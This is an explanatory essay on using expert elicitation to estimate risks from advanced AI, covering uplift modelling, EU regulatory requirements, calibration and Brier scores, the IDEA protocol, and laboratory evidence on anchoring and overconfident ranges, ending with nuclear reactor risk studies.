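# Expert judgement in assessing dangerous AI capabilities: anchoring, calibration and the limits of elicited probabilities

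## Why experts are asked for probabilities, and how it is done

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject well. Engineers, ecologists and health economists use it when data are absent or uninformative and somebody still has to make a critical decision (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, 2022). People who assess the risks of advanced AI are often in that position. They put specialists' estimates into a risk model, which breaks a harmful scenario, such as a criminal group extorting money from a large company, into steps and quantities and combines their values into an overall risk.

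### From what a model can do to how much harm follows

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers test for these capabilities directly by giving the system tasks and counting how many it completes. Risk, by contrast, is how likely harm is and how large it would be. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the non-profit SaferAI, that the leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are the source of the risk but do not measure it.

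Their own method treats the risk from a given type of cyberattack as the product of four factors: how many groups attempt it, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when one does. Suppose, for illustration, that without useful AI help 100 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The baseline is then $40 million in expected damage a year. If an AI system raises the chance of success to 7%, expected damage rises to $56 million. The increase, called the uplift, is two percentage points in the chance of success, or $16 million in yearly damage. If the system also makes the attack easy enough that another 100 groups take it up, expected damage rises to $112 million. A test of the system's hacking skill helps estimate the 7% success rate but is a poor guide to the number of groups,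 which matters more in this example.

How large an uplift looks also depends on the baseline. A rise of two percentage points is a 40% increase from a baseline of 5% but only a 10% increase from a baseline of 20%, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline.

The missing factors are hard to measure directly. Criminals do not enrol in trials, and the students or professional testers who stand in for them differ in motive, patience and fear of arrest. No ethics board would let volunteers try to build a pathogen, so experimenters use harmless substitutes, and somebody must then judge how well success with the substitute predicts success with a real pathogen. Some harms are also too rare for their past frequency to help much in estimating the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk, but the bound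 is loose. Thirty years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of nearly 10%, and that calculation assumes a constant chance, which AI might change. Finally, a developer that wants to decide in advance which safeguards a future model will need cannot yet test that model.

Experts fill these gaps because nothing better is available. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues describe heavy reliance on experts as a feature of early risk models, and expect more realistic tests and uplift studies to replace some of that judgement.

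Numerical forecasts are easier to check than verbal ones. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome. If the forecast is a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, somebody can go back and find the faulty assumption. Numbers can also be compared with a limit, which a word like "moderate" cannot. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

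### What the European Union requires

Risk estimation is now also a regulatory matter. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The duties themselves are binding, and Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures.

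Under Measure 3.4 of the chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories will estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. These risks cover at least four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and Measure 3.3 has a matching requirement for risk modelling. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but neither measure names a method that qualifies. The estimate can take forms including a probability distribution or a single qualitative score such as "moderate", so on its face a developer can comply without stating a probability.

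Expert judgement has a role in two other parts of the Code. The Code lists panels and interviews among the ways to gather background information. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and the Code explicitly allows them to give probability distributions and use surveys and pooled forecasts.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 specialists and found no consensus on the state of the art or best practice in AI risk modelling. They add that California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave most of the method undefined. As a result, regulators cannot easily compare assessments. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes this complaint about biological risk in *Managing Biological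 Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

The Code requires signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In setting the margin, they must consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. They can do this only if someone has recorded those assessments and compared them with what happened.

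### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that a probability can be a relative frequency or a subjective degree of belief. The 5% success rate in the example above is a relative frequency. The chance that criminals will cause a billion dollars of damage with a particular model next year is a degree of belief, because next year happens only once. An expert who puts that chance at 30% believes, roughly, that 30 cents would be a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the damage occurs.

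A single probability cannot be judged right or wrong at the end of the year unless it was 0% or 100%, but a series of them can be checked against what happened. An expert is calibrated if events happen about as often as the expert's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur.

It is easy to make forecasts that are calibrated but useless. Suppose 10 of 20 events occur. A forecaster who knows only that about half of such events happen, and says 50% every time, is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events to worry about. A second forecaster gives 90% to ten of the events, nine of which occur, and 10% to the other ten, one of which occurs. This forecaster is also calibrated, but the forecasts are far more informative.

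The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The first forecaster is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.1 on eighteen events and by 0.9 on two, which gives (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.09. A third forecaster who sorts the events exactly as the second does, but says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, is entirely wrong twice and scores 0.10. The penalty for overconfidence here is small compared with the reward for sorting the events well.

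The score is also proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best result when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30.

The Brier score barely penalises forecasters for underestimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one event in a hundred occurs. A forecaster who says 1% each time scores 0.0099, and one who says 0.1% each time scores 0.00998. The second has understated the risk tenfold, but their score is less than 1% worse. This matters for AI risk, where the worst outcomes are hopefully about as rare.

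Experts often give a range instead of a single probability. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) measure the calibration of such ranges by counting how often they contain the truth. An expert's 80% ranges should contain it on about eight questions in ten. An expert could achieve this by giving absurdly wide ranges, so Hemming and colleagues also measure informativeness, the width of an expert's ranges relative to the spread of everyone's answers. They acknowledge that nobody has checked whether these scores are proper scoring rules. Establishing calibration also takes many questions. On 13 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's 80% ranges would contain the truth 10.4 times on average, and anything from 9 to 12 would be unremarkable.

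### One elicitation from start to finish

In the same paper, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues describe a complete elicitation about events at Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2016, in enough detail to follow. The subject is far from AI, but Murray, Papadatos and colleagues later used the same procedure, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), with cybersecurity experts.

The team first wrote 14 questions, each about something that a monitoring programme was due to measure. One was about the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that the Australian Institute of Marine Science would count per two-minute survey tow at Rib Reef. Agencies that collect the data checked the wording, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous once the answers came in. The team supplied past data only where it was public and necessary for clarity, because seeing a number can pull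 people's estimates towards it.

Questions about AI need at least as much care. Nobody could score an answer to "Could this model help attackers?" A much better question is "If five experienced criminals have unrestricted access to a model that can solve this task, what is the probability that they produce working malware within three months?", although two experts may still disagree about what counts as working.

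The team then emailed 305 people, and 101 agreed to take part. The team explained the purpose and the instructions in a teleconference on 1 March 2016. Only 31 people reported attending, so most relied on the written version. Participants knew that they would be scored on accuracy, calibration and informativeness.

They then had two weeks to answer alone, and 76 did. Each question had four parts:

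- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the two ends of the range before their best guess, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes the same order in its account of IDEA. An expert who starts with a best guess may just add a little on either side of it, which makes the range too narrow. Participants could also write comments giving their reasons, and these became the basis for the discussion.

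Because the experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not comparable as they stand. One person's 30–60% at 60% confidence may express more doubt than another's 25–65% at 90%. The facilitator therefore rescales every range to a common level, 80% in the reef study, by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion:

new lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

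new upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

If an expert gives a best guess of 40%, a range of 30–60% and a stated confidence of 60%, rescaling the range to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. The lower side grows from 10 points to 13.3 and the upper side from 20 to 26.7, so the new range is about 27–67%.

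Hemming, Walshe and colleagues let experts choose their own confidence level because earlier research found less overconfidence when experts had to state it themselves. They say the answers are then rescaled to make comparison easier. Experts see the result and can change it if it misrepresents their judgement.

The formula is a convenience with no theory behind it. If each side of the range were half of a bell curve, the same expert's 80% range would be about 25–70%, which is close enough. At 95% confidence, however, the straight-line rule gives roughly 24–72%, while the bell curve gives 17–87%. The rule can also produce negative probabilities when the best guess is near zero. A best guess of 5% with a range of 1–20% at 50% confidence becomes −1.4% to 29% when rescaled to 80%, and the facilitator has to cut the lower end off at zero. The four answers also do not define a full probability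 distribution, because the question does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, or how the probability outside the range is split between the two ends. A risk modeller who needs a distribution must add assumptions that the expert never stated.

After collecting the first estimates, the team randomly divided the participants into eight groups of nine or ten. Each group received graphs of its members' anonymised answers, along with their comments. The groups then discussed the estimates by email for ten days, while a facilitator circulated each day's remarks and asked people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. Many of the resulting changes were simple corrections. One participant changed a best guess of 60 starfish per tow to 0.6. Another had thought Rib Reef was nearer to a different town and lowered their guess to 4 after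 checking its location. The eventual count was 0.14, so correcting that misunderstanding still left the guess almost thirty times too high.

Participants then revised their answers in private. Of the 58 in this second round, 45 changed at least one answer. Finally, the team took the arithmetic mean of each group's best guesses, and did the same for the lower and upper ends. Simple averaging makes the earlier corrections especially important. If nine people say 0.5 and the tenth says 60, the mean is 6.45, while the median (the middle answer) is still 0.5. Some protocols give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions with known answers.

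Despite this care, the team could score only 13 of the 14 questions, because the reporting of turtle strandings changed during the study. Scoring is harder for assessors of AI risk, because many of their questions concern hypothetical models or attackers, and no monitoring programme will ever provide the answers.

### Delphi and IDEA

IDEA descends from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, the experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. There may be several rounds, and many studies continue until the panel more or less agrees. The experts don't have to speak to one another, which keeps a senior or forceful colleague from swaying the others.

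IDEA keeps Delphi's private answers and feedback, but limits the process to two rounds of estimates with an open discussion between them. Unlike Delphi, it does not aim for agreement. According to Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and promote critical thinking, and the estimates are combined arithmetically afterwards. The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in that field, kept scores anonymous in both rounds, as Delphi does, to stop peer pressure from distorting individual judgements.

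The IDEA protocol is popular partly because it is inexpensive. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) recommends it partly because a team can run it remotely on a modest budget, and reports applications in biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting. Guidance for healthcare decisions from ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares five protocols, including IDEA and a modified Delphi.

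For risk modelling, the important difference is how each method treats disagreement. Suppose six experts put the chance that an attack succeeds at 5%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 50% and 60%. A panel under pressure to agree might settle on 30%, a figure that none of them believes. The mean, 28%, has the same problem. IDEA lets the experts keep their own answers, which a modeller can use directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the risk model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Some runs use the 5% and others the 60%, so the experts' disagreement produces a wide spread in the estimated harm.

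## Experiments on anchoring, overconfidence and question wording

An elicitation protocol reports the numbers experts give, whatever they are. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments showing how much such estimates depend on how the question is asked. A figure mentioned beforehand, the order of the questions or the units of the answer can all change an estimate. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, but a few experiments tested professionals on subjects they knew.

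### Anchoring

The best-known experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. People had watched the wheel spin and had no reason to think the number was informative, but their estimates still shifted towards it.

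One way to measure this effect is to divide the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the two anchors, which here gives 20 ÷ 55, or 36%. The result would be 0% if people ignored the anchors and 100% if their answers moved one for one with them.

Anchoring is one of the more reliable effects in psychology. *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014) reports a joint project that repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, and anchoring was stronger than in the original study. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stays large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the typical person given a high anchor answers higher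 than about 80% of the people given a low one.

The size of the effect varies a great deal around this average. About 94% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in the effect, and the rest is chance. Anchoring is weaker, or absent, when the number is random, when it measures something other than the quantity in question, or when people merely see it in passing. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a blog post on replication, reaches the same conclusion about numbers seen in passing and cites a 2020 meta-analysis by David Shanks and colleagues that agrees. *Anchoring in economics*, which pools 53 studies of what people will pay or accept for goods, also finds a smaller effect than the early reports did. The random number in the famous wheel of fortune experiment is therefore a fairly weak anchor, and a number that looks relevant has a stronger effect.

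Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether listing prices influence estate agents' appraisals in a 1987 study in Tucson, Arizona, which Plous describes in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter. The agents had twenty minutes to look round a house that an official appraisal had put at $135,000, and ten pages of information that included recent sales nearby. Only the listing price differed between the four groups, ranging from $119,900 to $149,900. Agents who saw the lowest price appraised the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw the highest at $128,754, so the appraisals moved by just under half the difference in price. Most of that increase came between the lowest listing price and the next, $129,900, and the average appraisal rose by only about $2,000 from there to $149,900. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found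 that agents' appraisals moved by 67% of the difference in listing price.

Some movement towards a listing price is sensible, since the price may reflect something the seller knows, such as a leaking roof. But when the researchers asked agents for the three main considerations behind each appraisal, only one in ten mentioned the listing price. The others may have been unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it, and either way their reasons would not have revealed the anchor.

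An experiment by Plous is closer to the judgements needed to assess AI risk, because it asked for the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Between January 1985 and May 1987, more than 2,000 people answered versions of a survey about nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before estimating the chance of war, some said whether it was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% (99% in one version). A third group gave estimates without being shown an anchor. Compared with that group, people shown the low anchor gave lower estimates and people shown the high anchor gave higher ones. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about them seemed to make a difference.

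That last result seems to conflict with *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which those who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected by anchors. The subject may explain the difference, since someone can know a lot about missiles and still have little idea how likely a war is. If so, experts on malware or pathogens may have the same trouble estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

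George Quattrone and colleagues found in 1984 that absurd anchors moved people's estimates as much as more plausible ones did. They asked whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and whether the average textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Plous concludes that talk of best and worst cases can anchor people unintentionally. A lurid scenario at the start of a risk workshop could raise the estimates even of people who find it ridiculous.

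### Two explanations and their troubles

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Someone who has just considered 65% decides it is too high, works downwards, and stops too soon, at the first figure that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 10% works upwards and also stops too soon.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, in which people recall evidence that fits the anchor. To decide whether 65% could be right, a person looks for facts that support it, such as the large number of countries in Africa. Those facts are still fresh when the person gives an estimate. A person who considers 10% may instead think of all the countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

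If anchoring occurs because people adjust too little from the anchor, people who are hurried or distracted should stay closer to it, since adjusting takes effort, and people with money at stake should move further away. If anchoring works through recall, the anchor should change which facts come to mind, and people who deliberately look for facts that point away from the anchor should be less affected.

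Tests have not fully supported either the adjustment account or the selective recall account. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, people with an extra mental task showed more anchoring, as the adjustment account predicts, but payment for accuracy made little or no difference, which is harder to explain by adjustment. On balance, the results fit adjustment, or accounts based on noise in people's judgements, better than selective recall. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the prediction that people with less time give estimates closer to the anchor, and did not find this in four studies with 898 people. They propose discarding the current version of the model, but still think some other version of adjustment is the most promising idea. They also cite a 2019 paper in which Adam Harris and colleagues report failing to replicate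 one of the key results behind selective recall.

Anchoring may have a simpler explanation than either theory supposes, which is that people treat the anchor as a hint. The metastudy found weaker effects when the anchor looked less informative about the answer. This matters for elicitation because a number supplied by a panel's organisers looks very informative. An expert who moves towards it may be reasoning well, provided that the number is good and the expert isn't counting the same evidence twice. Although a shift towards the wheel's number in the laboratory is clearly an error, a shift towards the organisers' number doesn't by itself show whether the expert made a mistake.

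### The order of questions, and splitting an event into parts

People also supply their own anchors as they work through a problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median answer was 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order and gave a median of 2,250. Apparently both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards. The correct answer is 40,320, so the medians were too low by factors of 79 and 18. Averaging the two groups' answers would have removed the effect of the order but left most of the error.

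Order also affects judgements that involve no arithmetic. In a 1986 study that Plous cites, jurors who considered the possible verdicts from harshest to most lenient reached harsher verdicts than those who started with the most lenient.

Risk models add a further complication because they split an event into parts to be estimated separately. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a branching list of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% of cases to "all other problems". The researchers removed several major branches for another group, whose figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes. The group assigned it only 14%. Car mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

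The opposite effect appears when a question divides a category into named parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes. When other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings it to mind better than a broad label does. If one panel estimates the risk from "AI-assisted attacks on hospitals" and another with the same knowledge estimates ransomware, theft of records and sabotage of equipment separately, the second panel's total will probably be larger. It isn't necessarily less accurate, because the broad question may have led the first panel to overlook something.

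Even without these effects, people are bad at combining chances in their heads. Plous notes that when asked how large a group must be before two members probably share a birthday, most people say about 183. The correct answer is 23, because the many small chances of a match add up faster than most people expect. Similarly, ten independent routes to a serious incident, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance of at least one incident.

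Splitting an attack into successive steps lets a computer multiply the probabilities correctly, but errors in the estimates for each step also multiply. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If an anchor raises each estimate by five points, to 85%, the overall estimate rises by about a third, to 44%.

### Ranges that are too narrow

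Asking for a range instead of a single number lets experts express uncertainty, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, describe a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in which people gave ranges they were 50% confident contained the true value of quantities such as American egg production. About 33% of the ranges did. The shortfall is larger at higher confidence. In the literature that McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) review in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, 90% ranges usually contain the true value 30–60% of the time.

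McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, to answer 40 questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the truth. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education could not be mistaken for effects of expertise. On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%. On questions about other quantities, the gap was larger, at 43% for experts and 36% for novices.

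Although scores on the percentage questions were similar, experts' ranges differed in two ways that matter for risk models. Their midpoints were closer to the truth, which should have raised the experts' score, but the ranges were also narrower, which lowered it again. There is therefore more reason to consult experts for a good central estimate than for a measure of how wrong that estimate might be. People who consult them may not realise this. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results, the students expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

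If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that contains the truth only 44% of the time would have to be nearly three times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The rescaling step in the IDEA protocol cannot make this correction, because it treats the expert's stated confidence as accurate.

The wording of a question can determine whether people are overconfident or underconfident about the same quantities. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values that they thought a quantity had only a 10% chance of falling below or above. The true value fell beyond each limit 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. Another group received the first group's median answers and judged the odds that the true value lay beyond them. This group was underconfident, as events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

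*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that the overconfidence people show when producing ranges almost disappears when they judge how likely those same ranges are to contain the truth. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a similar finding by Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen. Their participants produced ranges that were supposed to be 90% certain, but later put the chance that their own ranges were right much lower, such as at 50%. This suggests that people have some sense of how little they know, but that asking them for a 90% range doesn't reveal it.

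Asking for the two ends of a range separately also reduces overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes work by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, who compared people giving a single 80% range with people giving a lower limit and an upper limit separately, each with 90% confidence. The two requests are mathematically equivalent, but the single range produced more overconfidence. In one such comparison, the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them in one step and 57% when they gave each end separately. Soll and Klayman suggest that separate questions make people draw on more evidence, because a reason why a number might be low is seldom a reason why it might be high.

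### Very small probabilities

Most laboratory questions have answers within a familiar range. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the population of Tanzania as an example. The largest countries have about a billion people, and a country with fewer than ten thousand would be unusual, so plausible guesses span about five orders of magnitude. There is no such familiar range for the probability that bioterrorism will cause human extinction by 2050, which could be one in a hundred or one in a hundred billion without defying common sense.

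*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament on threats to humanity run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. Specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, spent four months trying to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's views much. In the Institute's survey of the public, however, changing the form of the question shifted estimates greatly. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk was 5%. When the form asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities for comparison, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

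The second figure is smaller by a factor of 750,000. In a risk model with a possible loss of $1 trillion, the first figure gives an expected loss of $50 billion and the second gives about $67,000. Both the odds format and the examples could plausibly have contributed to the change, but it isn't clear how much each did. When asked for a percentage, people tend to give a whole number between 1 and 99, and a person who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001%. A list of examples that includes very unlikely events gives people several tiny numbers to anchor on. The result also doesn't show which answer people believed. Many of them probably had no settled belief on the subject and formed one from the questionnaire itself.

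Question format may have less effect on specialists who have thought about extinction for years, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with odds. That is a reasonable guess, but a survey of the public cannot confirm it. An assessor could ask each expert for the same probability in both formats and return the two answers for comparison. If they differ by a factor of a hundred, the assessor should at least let the expert explain the difference rather than average them.

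### What helps, and how much

Warning people about overconfidence is the easiest remedy to try. Block and Harper tested a warning and several changes to the question, using quantities unfamiliar to the participants. The table gives the percentage of ranges that contained the true value and includes the result of Alpert and Raiffa's earlier attempt.

| Remedy | Stated confidence | Without it | With it |
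|---|---|---|---|
| Printed warning against overconfidence | 50% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Extensive feedback and a plea to widen the ranges (Alpert and Raiffa) | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| Best guess made first but kept in mind | 90% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Best guess written down first | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% |
| Best guess written down first, repeated in another experiment | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% |

Each successful remedy improved calibration by about ten points. This closed much of the gap for people giving 50% ranges, but left those giving 90% ranges about 45 points short. Alpert and Raiffa's plea included the words "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", so a lack of emphasis was probably not the problem. In a preliminary experiment by Block and Harper, telling people that overconfidence exists without warning them against it had no effect.

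The IDEA protocol asks for the two ends of a range before the best guess, to keep the range from being too narrow. Block and Harper found that people gave wider ranges when they wrote down a best guess first. Their experiments compared this with asking for a range alone, so they did not directly test IDEA's order, but they do undermine the usual argument for it. Writing down a guess may widen ranges by making people less confident in their ability to estimate the quantity. People who had written one rated that ability at 3.5 out of 10, against 4.3 for people who had not.

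The evidence is better for IDEA's practice of letting experts choose their own level of confidence. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a trial that asked experts much the same four questions. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. They were still overconfident by about 12 points, substantially less than in previous studies, although the margin of error runs from 3.5 to 20.3 points. The older method, which assigned the confidence level, also asked for the two limits before the best guess, so the order of the questions cannot explain the improvement.

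The best-known remedy for anchoring is to consider the opposite. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that car experts who first listed reasons why a suggested price was wrong showed less anchoring when they valued the car. Plous recommends a related method, imagining an equally extreme anchor on the other side, but reports no test of it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that a debiasing intervention reduced anchoring in a randomised comparison, which is better evidence than a pattern across published studies. The two kinds of evidence differ on payment for accuracy. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links such incentives to smaller effects across the literature, but the metastudy found little or no benefit when it varied them deliberately.

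Varying the order of questions between respondents still exposes each person to some order effect, but it stops everyone from being exposed to the same one and lets the organisers see how large the effect is. McKenzie and colleagues gave half their students the prediction questions in reverse and found that the expected score was 6.4 out of 10 when the question about it came first and 6.0 when it came last. The method cannot correct an error common to both orders, as in the multiplication experiment, where both gave answers that were far too low.

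Practice with clear, immediate feedback can do more than any of these. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that large amounts of such practice reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides the feedback. Assessors of catastrophic AI risk get almost none. Training before the elicitation may be more feasible. In a 1982 study cited by McKenzie and colleagues, professional auditors who had received detailed training in probability distributions gave ranges for account balances that were meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, and did so 93% of the time. However, the auditors were also working with familiar material and could revise their answers, and the study had no untrained group for comparison, so training may not fully explain the result.

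Facilitators cannot realistically screen a panel for experts who resist anchoring, because existing tests do not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility to it. Röseler, Weber and colleagues report this in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, based on more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

### Where AI risk questions resemble the experiments

A typical question about uplift gives the expert a baseline, such as 5% of attacks succeeding without AI, and asks what the figure would be with the model. Anchoring tends to be strong when a number is on the same scale as the answer, comes from a source the expert has reason to trust, and appears just before the estimate, as this baseline does. The organisers can hardly leave the baseline out, because an expert cannot estimate a change without knowing where it starts. They can ask for the expert's own baseline before giving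 theirs, or explain how weak the evidence for theirs is, which should make the expert less likely to treat it as a hint.

Assessors may also show experts a series of test tasks in order of difficulty and ask how much a model that can solve each one would help an attacker. The answer for the easiest task then becomes a natural starting point for the next, much as the first few numbers did in the multiplication problem. The order can also lead experts to expect risk to rise steadily with difficulty, although a hard task may have little to do with the harm. Organisers of panels on AI and cyberattacks have reported signs of anchoring. A simple way to check whether task order contributes to it would be to reverse the order for half the experts.

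Experts are sometimes asked to review a finished risk model that already contains all the estimates. In the closest experiments, Block and Harper showed people another participant's best guesses and, in some experiments, told them they were free to ignore them. People's answers correlated with those guesses at about 0.4 to 0.5, but seeing the guesses did not make the answers more accurate. People who saw them still rated their own ability at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 4.3 among people who had seen no guesses. If reviewers of a risk model behave the same way, their approval will add less independent evidence than it appears to, and they will feel more certain than they should. Asking them for their own estimates before they see the model would avoid this.

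An analyst cannot use the effect sizes from these experiments, such as the 36% from the wheel of fortune or the 49% from the Tucson agents, to correct an expert's answer. A baseline is more informative than a wheel, the experts know more than most participants did, and they may discuss their answers before revising them. Some of these differences should weaken anchoring and others strengthen it. To measure the effect in a particular panel, the organisers would have to give a random half of the experts a different baseline or none. Even if the effect were as large as the laboratory average, they would need about 24 experts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting it.

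## Expert panels in nuclear safety and other fields

Most of the laboratory experiments asked questions with known answers. Nuclear regulators have had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened, and they have argued about the results since the 1950s. In other fields, from volcanology to food safety, researchers have asked experts questions whose answers could later be checked, which makes it easier to judge how far to trust a panel.

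### The Reactor Safety Study

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how widely early estimates of reactor risk differed. In 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and settled on a probability of about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the true figure. In the mid-1960s, a contractor working from limited operating data concluded that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC published neither estimate.

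In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents systematically. His team of nearly 60 experts drew fault trees of the possible causes of an accident, and event trees, which trace a first failure to its possible consequences. The team used failure data on valves, pumps and other parts where it had them, and engineers' judgement elsewhere. The trees combined these smaller estimates into an overall probability of a core melt, so nobody had to guess that probability directly.

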